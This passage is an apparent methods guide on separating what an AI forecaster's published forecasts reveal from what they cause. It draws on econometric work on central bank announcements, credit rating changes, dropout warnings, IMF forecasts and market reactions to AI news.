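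**Thin markets.** When no trade happens exactly at the edge of a window, Gürkaynak and colleagues use the last price before the window opens and the first one after it closes. That works for interest-rate futures, which trade heavily around announcements. In a small prediction market, the last trade may be two days old, which stretches a half-hour window to two days. Trade prices can also move when nobody has changed their mind. If buyers offer 49 and sellers ask 53, a sale at 49 followed by a purchase at 53 looks like a 4-point reaction. Using the midpoint between the two quotes avoids this.

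**Automated copying.** A trading program may buy whenever the AI's forecast is above the price. The price then moves within seconds, but the move reflects the program's rule rather than anyone's considered judgement. *Price as Focal Point* (2026) warns that many systems reading the same public signals may react at the same time, but concedes that evidence is still limited. If the forecaster uses market prices as an input, it may also mistake the effect of its own forecast for new evidence. For example, it publishes 60%, programs push the price to 54, and it treats that price as independent confirmation and publishes 62% the next day. Withholding the price from the forecaster prevents this feedback.

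**Reversals.** If the price goes from 50 to 54 and returns to 51 by the next day, the lasting pass-through is 0.1 instead of 0.4. Checking for a reversal takes more data, because more news arrives in a day than in half an hour. If the price typically moves by 10 points a day, it is hard to distinguish a lasting pass-through of 0.4 from none with only 25 releases. Some effects of Rasooly and Rozzi's random bets on Manifold were still visible after 60 days, which suggests that prices in thin markets can be slow to correct. Even a brief jump can matter if it frightens depositors into withdrawing their money.

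### Market reactions in 2025 and 2026

No published study seems to have measured, minute by minute, how markets react to a modern AI forecaster's releases. The best-known recent case involves a report about AI written by humans. On Sunday 22 February 2026, a small firm called Citrini Research posted "The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis", written as if in June 2028. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in Fortune that, in this scenario, AI had pushed American unemployment to 10.2% and the S&P 500 share index had fallen by 38%. In the preface, Citrini called the report "a scenario, not a prediction."

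The next day the S&P 500 fell by 1% and the Dow Jones index by 1.7%, according to City AM's *Citrini Research report rattles markets as AI fears deepen tech sell-off*. Companies named in the report fell further. Vlastelica and Ford write in *Taleb, Citrini fuel AI scare trade* that DoorDash and American Express fell by at least 6%, and Uber, Mastercard and Visa by at least 4%.

Other news also came out in the same window. President Trump had announced higher tariffs over the weekend, and the investor Nassim Taleb warned of bankruptcies among software companies. Anthropic published a post about using its Claude Code tool to modernise programs in COBOL, an old language that runs mainly on IBM machines. IBM's shares fell by 13.2%, which Reuters' *IBM posts steepest daily drop since 2000* (2026) attributes to that post. Because IBM is part of the Dow, attributing the index's whole fall to Citrini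 would include the effect of IBM's fall.

The timing within the day is ambiguous too. *Mr. Market's Malign Mood* (Sosnick, 2026) notes that the S&P 500 opened roughly flat and briefly rose, although the report had been out since Sunday. Perhaps investors needed time to digest a long text, or hadn't yet heard of it. The economist Paul Krugman pointed out in *When Extraterrestrials Attacked the Stock Market* that the report contained no new facts, and wrote only that it "may have played a role".

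Shares in the companies the report named fell more than others, so the report probably moved them. But Citrini had named those companies because they seemed vulnerable to AI, so the day's other AI news could have hurt them too. Nobody can calculate a pass-through, because the report gave no probabilities and nobody had recorded what readers expected. The fall in share prices is also no evidence that the report made mass unemployment in 2028 more likely.

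Wider windows make it impossible to separate such episodes. *AI Agents in Financial Markets* (2026), which presents its results as exploratory, finds its clearest pattern around another AI-related event on 24 February. But one of its main measures adds up returns from the trading day before an event to the trading day after, so the figure for 24 February includes the sell-off of 23 February. Around a labour-market report on 5 March, the paper finds average returns close to zero for companies that sell AI agents and more negative returns for financial companies that use them.

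Windows can also be too short. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) compares market reactions to two Chinese AI models. Markets reacted almost immediately to Kimi K3, but reacted to R1 in January 2025 only after the first analyses and adoption figures had appeared. A half-hour window around R1's release would have missed the reaction. The paper states that its figures are raw price changes, not causal estimates. They also measure reactions to model releases rather than to forecasts.

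The closest evidence on forecasts published by machines comes from an older paper, *Human Versus Machine*, which studied "robo-analysts", automated services that recommend which shares to buy. Prices reacted only weakly in the days around their recommendations, yet portfolios of the recommended shares went on to do significantly better than portfolios built from human analysts' recommendations. If the robo-analysts had succeeded by moving prices at once, the gains would have come at publication and left little for later buyers. This suggests foresight, although influence that took months to move prices could have produced the same pattern.

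## Separate what a forecast revealed from what it set in motion

A price that jumps as soon as a forecast appears is good evidence that people reacted to the forecast, but it doesn't show why. Suppose an AI forecaster gives a bank an unexpectedly high chance of failing, and depositors start withdrawing their money. They may have learned that the bank's loans are worth less than they thought, in which case the forecast revealed a problem the bank already had. Or the loans may be sound and each depositor may be afraid of being last in the queue, in which case the forecast created the problem.

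Central bank announcements are ambiguous in the same way, and economists have argued about them for more than twenty years. Miranda-Agrippino and Ricco (2019) describe two ways people who know less than the bank can read a surprise rise in interest rates. They should expect lower output and inflation if they think the bank has simply decided to be stricter, but higher output and inflation if they think it is responding to strong demand that they had not noticed.

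### Rate rises that made forecasters more optimistic

Higher interest rates discourage borrowing and spending, so a surprise rise should lead forecasters to expect more unemployment. In 2012, Campbell and colleagues checked this against the Blue Chip survey, which collects predictions from about 50 private forecasters at the start of each month. For each month with a Fed announcement, they calculated how far the average prediction changed, and fitted the equation

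change in prediction = constant + β × target surprise + γ × path surprise + everything else.

The two surprises are the target and path factors described earlier, which cover the current interest rate and later rates respectively. Between 1990 and 2007, a target surprise of one percentage point was associated with a fall of 0.2 to 0.3 points in expected unemployment. In data starting in 1994, when the Fed began publishing statements after its meetings, path surprises showed a similar pattern but target surprises did not. Expected inflation mostly rose, but only two of the sixteen estimates were statistically significant, one of them barely.

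Nakamura and Steinsson's *High Frequency Identification of Monetary Non-Neutrality* (2013, revised until 2018) found that forecasters expected faster growth after a surprise rise in interest rates. In *An Alternative Explanation for the "Fed Information Effect"* (2023), Bauer and Swanson repeated the calculation for 120 announcements and found that expected growth rose by 0.92 points per percentage point of surprise. A typical surprise is about 0.05 points, so expected growth typically changes by less than 0.05 points.

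The usual explanation is an information effect, in which forecasters take the rise as evidence that the Fed has seen signs of strength they missed. Bauer and Swanson trace the evidence for this idea to Christina and David Romer, who argued in 2000 that the Fed knew more about future inflation than private forecasters did, and that people could infer some of this knowledge from its rate changes. Later researchers found that if they excluded the early 1980s, when the Fed brought inflation down sharply, its inflation forecasts were no better than private ones.

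Nakamura and Steinsson used a model of the economy to estimate the size of the effect. In their model, an announcement can change people's beliefs about the natural rate of interest, the rate at which monetary policy neither stimulates nor slows the economy. They attributed about two thirds of the movement in inflation-adjusted interest rates to these changes in belief and one third to stricter policy.

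Even a large information effect need not change the economy much. Nakamura and Steinsson point out that most of the news in an announcement would have come out eventually, so the announcement matters only because people learn it sooner. Likewise, if the bank's auditors would have reported the bad loans in June, a forecast that reveals them in April tells depositors two months sooner. Those two months could still decide whether the bank survives, for instance if it would have used them to raise new capital.

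### Compare how two prices move

*Disentangling Monetary Policy, Central Bank Information, and Fed Response to News Shocks* (Jarociński and Karadi, 2025) summarises a method the pair introduced in 2020, which uses share prices to tell stricter policy from good economic news. Stricter policy lowers share prices because companies will earn less and investors put a lower value on future profits. Good news raises share prices, and it also raises interest rates because people expect the Fed to respond.

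| What the announcement contained | Interest rates | Share prices |
|---|---|---|
| A stricter policy | Rise | Fall |
| Good news about the economy | Rise | Rise |

Economists call assumptions like those in the table *sign restrictions*. An analyst applies them as follows:

1. Record how interest rates and share prices moved in a short window around each announcement.
2. Treat both movements as mixtures of two uncorrelated causes, a policy change and revealed information.
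3. Find every mixture that reproduces the variances and the correlation in the data, and discard those that contradict the table.
4. Use the remaining mixtures to split each surprise into a policy part and an information part.

Many mixtures usually survive the third step. To see why, measure each movement in standard deviations, so that it has a variance of 1. Every mixture that agrees with the table then has the form

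interest rates = cos θ × policy + sin θ × information
share prices = −cos φ × policy + sin φ × information,

where policy and information also have a variance of 1 and both angles lie between 0° and 90°. The correlation between the two prices is −cos(θ + φ). If the data show a correlation of −0.5, the angles must add up to 60°, but nothing in the data determines how to divide the 60° between them. Information accounts for sin²θ of the variance in interest rates, so its share could be anything from 0 to 75%. More announcements would make the correlation more precise without narrowing this range. Analysts often report a single figure from the middle, which makes the answer look more certain than it is.

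In *Delphic and Odyssean Monetary Policy Shocks* (2019), Andrade and Ferroni applied the same idea to 169 European Central Bank (ECB) meetings between 2002 and 2016. They used expected inflation instead of share prices, and measured it from inflation swaps, which are contracts whose price depends on future inflation. If expected interest rates and expected inflation rise together, the bank has probably revealed that the economy is stronger than people thought. If they move in opposite directions, it has probably signalled a departure from its usual policy.

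Andrade and Ferroni found that surprises about future interest rates had almost no average effect on share prices across the whole sample, because two opposite reactions largely cancelled out. When expected rates fell, share prices fell if the cause was bad news about the economy and rose if it was a promise of easier policy. The first reaction dominated before 2012. The second became more common afterwards, around the time the ECB began to give explicit guidance about its future rates.

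In one case from December 2015, the ECB cut a key interest rate from −0.2% to −0.3% and extended its bond purchases by at least six months. The method nevertheless classified this as a tightening of 10 basis points. The transcript of the press conference supports that classification, since journalists asked why the bank had done so little. Similarly, an AI forecast of a 40% chance of failure may reassure depositors who had feared 60%.

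The choice of the second price also affects the classification. Suppose a central bank reveals that oil will soon be scarce. Traders expect higher inflation and therefore higher interest rates, but they also expect lower profits, so share prices fall. The version with share prices would misclassify this information as a stricter policy, while the version with expected inflation would classify it correctly. This is Andrade and Ferroni's main argument for using expected inflation.

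### Subtract what the forecaster knew

Another method measures the Fed's private knowledge directly. Before each meeting, Fed staff prepare an internal forecast, long known as the Greenbook, which the Fed publishes about five years later. In 2016, Campbell and colleagues took its predictions of inflation, growth and unemployment for the current quarter and the next four, and subtracted the latest Blue Chip averages of private forecasts. The fifteen differences are an estimate of what the Fed knew and private forecasters did not. The researchers condensed them into six factors, one short-term and one longer-term for each variable.

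They then used the factors from the current and previous meetings to predict how each announcement would move the interest rate that traders expected a year later. The predicted part of the movement is their measure of revealed information. The rest could be a promise, a change in policy, or information that the Greenbook did not contain. Finally, they checked which part went with changes in the Blue Chip predictions:

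| Change in next quarter's prediction, per percentage point | Whole movement | Part explained by the Greenbook | Rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth | 0.66 | 2.88 | −0.01 |
| Unemployment | −0.21 | −0.88 | −0.01 |

The puzzling optimism came entirely from the part that the Greenbook explained. This supports the information explanation, although the Greenbook explained only about a fifth of the variance in the expected interest rate. Most of its explanatory power came from the previous meeting's forecast, possibly because the committee took several weeks to absorb its staff's work.

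Miranda-Agrippino and Ricco (2021), in *The Transmission of Monetary Policy Shocks*, also removed the part of each surprise that the Fed's internal forecasts could explain, then used the remainder to estimate how tighter policy affects the economy. The puzzle disappeared, and a surprise rate rise weakened demand, employment and credit and lowered asset prices.

A surprise that internal forecasts fail to explain may not be a policy change. Andrade and Ferroni found that the ECB's staff forecasts did not explain its surprises about future rates, even though markets often reacted as if the bank had revealed something about the economy. They suggest that the bank also conveys information missing from those forecasts, such as which risks it considers most serious.

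The opposite error is also possible, because some of the apparent private knowledge may be public. The Blue Chip survey takes place at the start of the month, and the Fed's staff may finish their forecast two weeks later. News published in between affects the difference between the two forecasts, so a widely reported rise in employment could look like something only the Fed knew. Bauer and Swanson report that public forecasts can remove the confusing part of a surprise about as well as the Greenbook can, which suggests that the result doesn't depend on secret knowledge.

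### Check whether both sides read the same news

Bauer and Swanson argue that the Fed and the forecasters were mostly reacting to the same news. The Fed's announcements came on average on the 17th of the month, well after the survey. Suppose a strong employment report appears on the 5th. Forecasters respond by raising their growth predictions by 0.10 points, and the Fed responds by raising rates 0.05 points more than traders expected. The unexpected rate rise lowers the growth predictions by 0.03 points. By the next survey, predicted growth is up 0.07 points, and anyone who ignores the employment report will conclude that the rate rise made forecasters optimistic.

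It may seem strange that the Fed could surprise traders who had read the same report. In Bauer and Swanson's model, they misjudge how strongly it will respond:

surprise = (actual response − expected response) × state of the economy + deviation from the usual rule.

If traders expect the Fed to respond by 0.4 for each unit of economic strength and it actually responds by 0.5, an economy with a strength of 2 produces a surprise of 0.2, even though the Fed has no private information and is following its usual rule. Traders could keep making this mistake for years if the Fed was gradually becoming more responsive, and Bauer and Swanson cite evidence that it was.

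Their first kind of evidence comes from adding the missing news to the equation. They included surprises in employment, growth and inflation figures, along with earlier movements in share and commodity prices. For 217 announcements between 1990 and 2019, the results changed sign:

| Change in prediction, per percentage point of surprise | Ignoring news | Controlling for news |
|---|---|---|
| Unemployment | −0.39 | +0.33 |
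| Growth | +0.33 | −0.59 |

When the equation includes the news, a surprise rise in rates has the textbook effects, and the equation explains 65% of the variance in the unemployment predictions instead of 2%. The same news explains 12 to 20% of the variance in the Fed's surprises, which would be hard to understand if the surprises contained only information that the public lacked.

The second kind of evidence comes from asking the forecasters. In July 2019, Bauer and Swanson wrote to all 52 firms in the Blue Chip survey, and 36 replied. If rates rose unexpectedly, 18 would lower their growth predictions, 13 would leave them unchanged, and none would routinely raise them. The other 5 said it would depend on other factors. Of the 34 who answered a question about the Fed's published projections, 24 said they did not revise their predictions in response. One wrote, "I trust my outlook more than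 the Fed's." Bauer and Swanson acknowledge that forecasters have commercial and personal reasons to say such things. Keeping the replies confidential removed the commercial motive, but vanity could still have influenced the answers.

The third kind of evidence comes from market reactions. Bauer and Swanson picked the ten announcements that contributed most to the puzzle. If these had revealed good news, share prices should have fallen less than usual after a surprise rate rise, or even gone up. Instead they fell by 8.0% per percentage point of surprise, compared with 7.1% for the other announcements. Ten cases are too few to establish a difference, but they don't support the information explanation.

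The Fed also had little forecasting advantage to reveal. Between 1990 and 2013, its predictions of unemployment over the current and next three quarters had a typical error of 0.42 percentage points, the same as Blue Chip's. Its growth predictions were slightly worse, and it did better only on inflation in the very near term. The Fed's staff can read the private forecasts before making their own, so any useful information that only they had should have made their forecasts more accurate than the private ones. This argument is the most persuasive because it does not depend on how anyone interprets a market reaction.

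Bauer and Swanson do not claim to have ruled out an information effect. The normal effect of higher interest rates could hide a small one, and their results apply only to the announcements of the Fed's rate-setting committee. Their criticism also mainly concerns the monthly predictions. News published on the 5th cannot explain why prices moved within half an hour on the 17th, unless traders had misjudged how the Fed would react to it.

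### Separate all three effects

Jarociński and Karadi accept that shared news distorts the estimates but argue that an information effect exists as well. They split a surprise into three parts:

surprise = F × (Fed's view − market's view) + (F − M) × market's view + deviation.

F is how strongly the Fed responds to the economy, and M is how strongly the market thinks it responds. Suppose F is 0.5 and M is 0.4. The Fed scores the strength of the economy at 3, while the market scores it at 2. The Fed also sets its rate 0.1 higher than its usual rule requires. The market therefore expects a rate of 0.8 and gets 1.6. The Fed's different view of the economy accounts for 0.5 of the 0.8 surprise, the market's mistake about the Fed's response for 0.2, and the departure from the rule for 0.1.

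Share prices help isolate the first part. If the Fed reveals that the economy is stronger than people thought, shares should rise. If it responds more strongly than expected to news that is already public, the only new thing is the higher interest rate, so shares should fall. They should also fall if the Fed departs from its rule. To distinguish the last two cases, Jarociński and Karadi calculate how much of the interest-rate surprise people could have predicted from earlier public news. The predictable part mainly reflects the market's mistake about how strongly the Fed would respond.

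These restrictions still leave a wide range of answers, so the paper also compares 358 announcements by the rate-setting committee with 328 other events that had large market reactions, such as speeches by the Fed's chair. Public news predicts 19% of the variance in surprises from the committee's announcements but only 6% in those from the other events, which suggests that the mix of causes differs between the groups. If each cause always moves interest rates and share prices in the same proportions, comparing groups with different mixes helps to determine those proportions.

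Adding the comparison between groups changes the results considerably. A central estimate attributes 25% of the variance in share prices around the events to revealed information when it uses the restrictions alone, and 48% when it also uses the comparison. For the predictable part of the interest-rate surprises, the figure falls from 24% to 1%. Anyone who saw only one of these calculations would overestimate how much the data can determine.

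Jarociński and Karadi find that output and prices rise for a time after the Fed reveals good news, even when they control for shared news. They also test Bauer and Swanson's approach by looking at share-price movements that interest-rate surprises do not explain. Output and prices tend to rise after shares do, which we would not expect if those movements were noise. An information effect would explain this, but so might a change in investors' willingness to take risks, which some researchers treat as a separate cause.

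The two sides disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Jarociński and Karadi find larger information effects at speeches and other events than at committee announcements, the only events Bauer and Swanson study. When Jarociński and Karadi look only at committee announcements, they cannot reliably distinguish an information effect from a reaction to shared news, so their February 2025 draft leaves the size of the effect there unresolved. Both sides agree that raw surprises mix several causes, and that the effect of stricter policy looks larger once the other causes are removed. An evaluator in 2026 would therefore be wise to rule out shared news before concluding that a forecast revealed anything.

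### A forecast that a bank will fail

In a hypothetical example, a regional bank has a third of its loans in office buildings. An AI forecaster publishes a 40% chance that the bank will fail within a year, when its readers had expected 15%. Over the next two days, customers withdraw 8% of their deposits. The evaluator wants to know whether the customers withdrew money because they learned something about the bank's loans or because they feared that other customers would withdraw theirs.

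The prices of similar assets can help, because they depend on the value of office loans and not directly on whether this bank's customers panic. Such assets include bonds backed by comparable loans and shares in companies that own offices in the same cities.

| What the forecast did | Withdrawals | Prices of similar assets |
|---|---|---|
| Revealed that the loans were bad | Rise | Fall |
| Set off a run on a sound bank | Rise | Hardly change |

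Suppose the bonds normally move by about 0.2% in a half-hour without a release. If they fall by 1.5% just after the forecast appears, bond traders have probably learned something about office loans. If they move by 0.1% while customers queue outside the bank, a run is the more likely explanation.

With many releases about different banks, the evaluator can estimate how much revealed information and runs each contributed to withdrawals. If a run has no effect on the prices of similar assets within the window, the share of the variance in withdrawals that comes from revealed information is the square of the correlation between withdrawals and price falls. A correlation of 0.5 therefore attributes 25% of the variance to revealed information and 75% to runs. Assuming zero effect gives a single estimate instead of a range because it is a stronger assumption than specifying only the effect's direction.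 If unrelated news also moves the prices of the similar assets, it weakens the correlation and makes the estimate of revealed information's share too low.

The assumption of no effect can fail when the bank has to sell office loans quickly to repay its customers, because the sale lowers the loans' price and may also lower the prices of similar bonds. A run on a sound bank then looks like the discovery of bad loans. The order of events can distinguish the two, because traders who have learned something should react within minutes, before most customers have withdrawn money, whereas forced sales come after the withdrawals.

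The test can also make real information look like a run. The forecaster may have suspected fraud because the bank's accounts were inconsistent. Fraud at one bank is not evidence about office loans elsewhere, so the bonds should not move, even if the forecaster's reasoning was sound. Bond prices can also stay still because the bonds rarely trade.

An evaluator may not have to wait five years to use the forecaster's records. If the operator cooperates, the evaluator can list the documents the system read and run it again without each one. If the forecast drops from 40% to 18% when the system does not see an obscure court filing about the accounts, that filing is the most likely source of any new information. If every important document had already been on the front pages, the forecast could reveal little beyond the system's reasoning. The evaluator can also check the system's earlier sealed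 forecasts of loan losses. If they were no more accurate than those of ordinary bank analysts, the system probably had no great advantage.

The same news may prompt both a forecast and the event it predicts. Suppose a large property company defaults on its debts at nine in the morning. The AI reads about it and publishes a forecast about a bank at noon, and customers who have heard the same news withdraw their money in the afternoon. The withdrawals would follow the forecast even if no customer had seen it. The evaluator should check whether withdrawals were already rising before noon, and whether customers also withdrew money from similar banks about which the AI had published nothing. Asking a sample of customers what they had read also helps, though people do not always know why they acted.

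Some forecasts reveal information about how likely a run is. Suppose the AI correctly reports that 90% of the bank's deposits exceed the government insurance limit. Customers have learned a fact, but it matters to them mainly because other customers may act on it. The value of the loans has not changed, so the prices of similar assets do not move, and the test indicates a run. The withdrawals then result both from what the forecast revealed and from what it set in motion, and the evaluator should report how the estimate changes when they are counted as one or the other.

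## Use past records and natural experiments

Many evaluations begin after the forecaster has published everything for years, and its operator may refuse to start sealing forecasts for an experiment. The evaluator then has to search the existing record for occasions when a forecast was higher or lower for a reason unrelated to the event. Economists call these *natural experiments*.

### Why a complete record may not be enough

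Suppose an AI forecaster reads companies' accounts, condenses each company's troubles into a score x between 0 and 1, and publishes a default probability of p = 0.8x. The forecasts are perfectly calibrated. The true probability is

default probability = a × x + b × p,

where a is the direct effect of the troubles and b is the effect of the forecast, for instance on lenders. Because p always equals 0.8x, the record reveals only the sum a + 0.8b, which is 0.8. Very different worlds fit it equally well:

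| a | b | Why companies default |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0 | Only because of their troubles |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | Half because of their troubles, half because of the forecast |
| 0 | 1 | Only because of the forecast |

More data would not help, because the record never contains two companies with the same score and different forecasts. Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022) proved in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* that this problem applies to any deterministic forecast. If the same inputs always produce the same forecast, an evaluator cannot separate the forecast's effect on the outcome from the effect of the inputs, even with every input and every forecast.

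Statistical software will still return an answer, but it can be wrong. In one simulation by Mendler-Dünner and colleagues, which used census data on incomes, a model learned to predict outcomes from people's characteristics and an earlier system's forecasts, and it attributed the whole outcome to the forecasts. When the researchers replaced the earlier system, this model made larger errors than one that had ignored the forecasts. *Actions Have Consequences* (2026) concludes that a test must deliberately change the forecasts themselves, as in a randomised trial. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues are more hopeful about existing records and describe three exceptions.

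The simplest exception is a forecaster that sometimes gives different numbers for the same inputs. Language models usually do this because they choose their words partly at random, so one run might give a merger 76% and the next 84%. An evaluator can rerun the system on the documents it originally read and subtract its average answer from the published one, which leaves only the random part. If that part is typically 5 points, and mergers respond to forecasts as in the earlier example (R(p) = 0.30 + 0.6p), detecting the influence requires about 1,600 mergers. Many systems average several runs, which removes most of this useful randomness. Averaging 25 runs would shrink the 5 points to 1 and raise the number of mergers needed to about 40,000.

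The reruns must use the original version of the model, without access to later news. They support conclusions only about forecasts the system might have published. If every rerun falls between 70% and 90%, the record cannot show what effect a forecast of 20% would have had.

A second exception applies when a forecaster publishes categories instead of fine-grained numbers. Two almost identical companies can then fall on opposite sides of a boundary, one labelled "low risk" and the other "high risk". If everything else that affects default changes smoothly with the inputs, a sudden jump in defaults at the boundary must come from the label.

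The third exception applies when the forecasting model is more complex than the process it predicts. Suppose a company's troubles, x, have a linear effect on its default probability, but the forecast follows a curve, p = 0.5x + 0.3x². If the record shows a default probability of 0.6x + 0.15x², the x² term can only have come from the forecast. Dividing 0.15 by 0.3 shows that each percentage point added to the forecast raises the default probability by half a point. This works in simulations because the researchers built the process and know it is simple. Nobody knows that about mergers or bank failures, so this exception will rarely help with a real forecaster.

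All of this requires a record of what the forecaster actually published, which datasets rarely include. The omission matters whenever an operator replaces one forecaster with another. In a simple case where each point of forecast moves the outcome by b points, Mendler-Dünner and colleagues' result implies that a model trained on the old record without its forecasts gains an extra squared error of

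b² × average squared difference between the old and new forecasts.

With b = 0.5 and forecasts that typically differ by 20 points, the extra error is 0.25 × 0.04 = 0.01. An operator should therefore store every forecast, including unpublished ones, along with the time, the documents the system read, the model version and the recipients.

### Compare cases with different histories

Forecasters that update regularly offer another opportunity. Cheng, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Causal Inference out of Control*, studied platforms whose recommendations respond to what users watch and also influence what they watch next. Rewritten for a forecaster, their model has two equations:

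next state = effect of current state + effect of current forecast + new shock
current forecast = response to current state + carry-over from last forecast.

Suppose a system's weekly forecast for a bank is the average of the bank's current risk score and last week's forecast. Two banks have a score of 40 this week, but last week's forecasts for them were 60% and 20%, so their new forecasts are 50% and 30%. If banks like the first have scores 4 points higher a week later than banks like the second, each extra percentage point in the forecast has added 0.2 points to the risk score. The comparison works even though the system is deterministic, because last week's forecasts give banks with the same current score different new forecasts.

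Cheng and colleagues prove that this generally takes two unexpected shocks in a row. In the example, the first gives the banks different forecasts, and the second brings them to the same current state. The researchers therefore advise auditors to look at periods just after surprising news.

The key assumption, which could easily fail here, is that the past matters only through the current state and the current forecast. The bank with the higher forecast was in worse trouble last week, and if some of that trouble persists without appearing in its score, the estimated effect of the forecast will include the effect of that trouble. Controlling for several weeks of history helps, but comparable cases soon run out. Cheng and colleagues showed this with American avocado prices and sales from 2015 to 2018, which they sorted into high and low. When they controlled only for the latest sales, a high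 price reduced the next period's sales by about 15%. When they controlled for nine periods, 26% of the data had a sales history that never occurred together with a high price, so they could not calculate a high price's effect.

### Cut-offs: dropout warnings in Wisconsin

Since 2012, Wisconsin's education department has estimated how likely each pupil in grades 5 to 8 is to finish high school on time. Schools mainly use the risk label that comes with each estimate. The software adds about 3 points to the estimate to allow for error, and labels the pupil high-risk if the result is below 78.5%. A pupil with an estimate of 75% is labeled high-risk, while one with 76% is labeled moderate-risk. The department recommends that schools help high-risk pupils first.

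In *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023) compared pupils within one point of each cut-off. They fitted a separate line to the graduation rates on each side and measured the gap between the lines at the cut-off, a method called *regression discontinuity*.

| Change of label | Pupils near the cut-off | Change in graduation rate | 95% confidence interval |
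|---|---|---|---|
| Low to moderate risk | 2,746 | +2.2 points | −2.7 to 7.1 |
| Moderate to high risk | 1,888 | +4.8 points | −2.0 to 11.6 |

If the warnings work, they should raise the graduation rate. Both estimates show an increase, but either could be due to chance. The study had data on roughly 215,000 pupils, but so few were close to a cut-off that it could reliably detect only effects of about 10 points or more. In *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025) describe the effects as "weak or null", which is a little harsh, since 4.8 points is about the difference in graduation rates between a school at the 35th percentile and one at the 85th. An earlier randomised trial of warning systems in 73 schools found slightly less chronic absence after a year and no effect on suspensions or poor grades.

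The same study shows why poor calibration is weak evidence of influence. The software's estimates were far too low. White pupils given about a 35% chance of graduating on time did so about 80% of the time. A warning label that adds 5 points, or even 12, cannot account for that 45-point gap. Those estimated effects strictly apply only to pupils near the cut-offs, so the warnings may have helped the weakest pupils more, but most of the gap is probably forecasting error.

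An AI forecaster's record can contain a similar cut-off if a customer acts on a fixed rule, like the fund that backs start-ups with at least a 60% chance of survival. The evaluator would compare start-ups at 59% with those at 61%. This fails if start-ups can request new forecasts until one reaches 60%, because the most persistent founders will then end up just above the line. An unusually large number of forecasts at 60% and 61% would be a warning sign. The comparison also measures only the effect of crossing the line, so it misses the influence of other investors who respond gradually to every extra point.

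### Optimistic and cautious forecasters at the IMF

Some forecasters are habitually more optimistic than others, so if questions are assigned to forecasters at random, the forecasts depend partly on chance. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) comes close to random assignment. It publishes growth forecasts for all its member countries, and the mission chief in charge of each country's forecast regularly moves to a new country.

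Beaudry and Willems (2018), in *On the Macroeconomic Consequences of Over-Optimism*, identified 705 mission chiefs since 1990 and measured the typical optimism of those who had covered more than one country. For each country, they calculated the chief's optimism only from that chief's forecasts for other countries. If a chief had covered Albania, Rwanda and Thailand, for example, the figure for Rwanda came from the forecasts for Albania and Thailand.

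If a chief's growth forecasts elsewhere had been one percentage point more optimistic, the three-year forecast for the new country overshot by an extra 0.10 points, and the probability of a recession at the end of those three years rose by about 1.7 points. Dividing 1.7 by 0.10 gives an estimated 17-point rise in the probability of a recession for each point of excessive optimism. Economists call this an *instrumental variable* estimate because it uses only the part of the optimism that came from the chief.

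Beaudry and Willems then added a second measure of optimism, the team's error in forecasting the next year's growth. The estimated effect fell to between 7 and 10 points, and they settled on about 8, compared with an average recession risk of 25%. The two measures should produce compatible estimates, but a standard test rejected this in one of four versions (p = 0.037). The direction of the effect is therefore better established than its size.

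Their preferred explanation is that governments and private borrowers take on more debt after a higher forecast. Growth is faster for about two years and slower from the fourth year onwards. The early rise may partly reflect accurate forecasts, but the pattern suggests that an optimistic forecast can be self-fulfilling at first and reduce growth later. An evaluator who stopped after two years could get the direction of the long-term influence wrong.

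The design assumes that the IMF does not send optimists to countries heading for trouble, which is plausible because nobody had measured the chiefs' optimism. It also assumes that a chief affects the economy only through the forecast, which is more doubtful because mission chiefs discuss policy with governments, and an optimist may press less hard for a cautious budget. Beaudry and Willems found no effect in advanced economies, where IMF forecasts carry less weight, and took this as support for the second assumption. But advanced economies also depend less on the IMF's advice, so the result does not show whether the effect elsewhere comes from the forecast or the advice.

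An operator that runs several models may create the same conditions by sending each question to whichever model is free. The evaluator would measure how optimistic each model is on other questions, then compare the outcomes of the questions each model handled. If one model's forecasts are typically 6 points higher and mergers respond as before, the comparison needs about 2,300 mergers per model. The comparison would be unreliable if the operator saves the best model for the hardest questions.

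### Rating changes without news about the borrower

A credit rating is a forecast of whether a borrower will repay. When an agency upgrades a town and the town then prospers, the agency may have foreseen the improvement or helped cause it by making loans cheaper. In 2010 the rating agency Moody's changed many ratings for a reason unrelated to the borrowers. It had been rating American towns, counties and school districts on a stricter scale than companies, and in April and May it moved them to the common scale. Ratings on bonds worth more than $2.2 trillion rose by up to three notches, while some already matched the common scale and did not change.

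Adelino, Cunha and Ferreira (2015), in a draft of *The Economic Effects of Public Financing*, compared the two groups using

effect = change among upgraded borrowers − change among the others.

This method, called *difference-in-differences*, removes the effect of anything that influenced both groups equally, such as the national recovery from the financial crisis. In the three years after the change, upgraded areas issued about 22% more debt relative to the others, and the interest rate on their new bonds fell by about 0.4 percentage points more. In the year of the change, employment grew about 6% more in local government and 3% more in private companies, and total income grew about 10% more.

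The comparison is only fair if the two groups would otherwise have developed in the same way. Their employment and income had followed similar trends for two years beforehand. The researchers also found that the two groups' ratings from S&P, a competing agency that had not changed its scale, did not diverge, so there was probably no hidden news about the upgraded borrowers. Even so, an income effect of 10% in a single year is surprisingly large. The version published in 2017 instead gives the effect as $1.90 of local income for every extra dollar that local governments spent.

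The upgrades could not reveal anything about a town's finances, so this design largely removes the information effect that complicates studies of central banks. Some of that effect remains because investors did learn how to compare a town's rating with a company's. The rest of the reaction came from rules that tie the reserves banks and insurers must hold to the ratings of the bonds they own. Like the fund's 60% rule, these rules create a commitment effect.

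Adelino and colleagues measured jobs and income, not defaults, so they did not test whether the higher ratings proved accurate. Cheaper loans probably made default less likely, at least at first. The upgrades also affected outcomes that Moody's was not forecasting. Cunha, Ferreira and Silva (2022) found in *Do Credit Rating Agencies Influence Elections?* that governing parties gained votes after the upgrades.

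AI forecasters change scale too. If an operator finds that events with a 70% forecast happen 76% of the time, it may correct all the system's forecasts overnight, even though the system has read no new documents. The correction is usually large for some probabilities and negligible for others, so researchers can compare the two groups. A rival system can take the place of S&P. If its forecasts for the same questions also rose that night, there was probably some news.

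### Outages as accidental sealing

ChatGPT outages usually have technical causes and cut off all users at once. Cheng, Lin and Zhao (2025), in *Does generative AI facilitate investor Trading?*, found that trading in American shares fell significantly during outages. Chong, in *Generative AI and the stock market*, reports that trading fell by roughly 10% across eight outages in 2023. The drop began about 30 minutes after the start of each outage, which suggests that investors use ChatGPT to digest information rather than to place orders.

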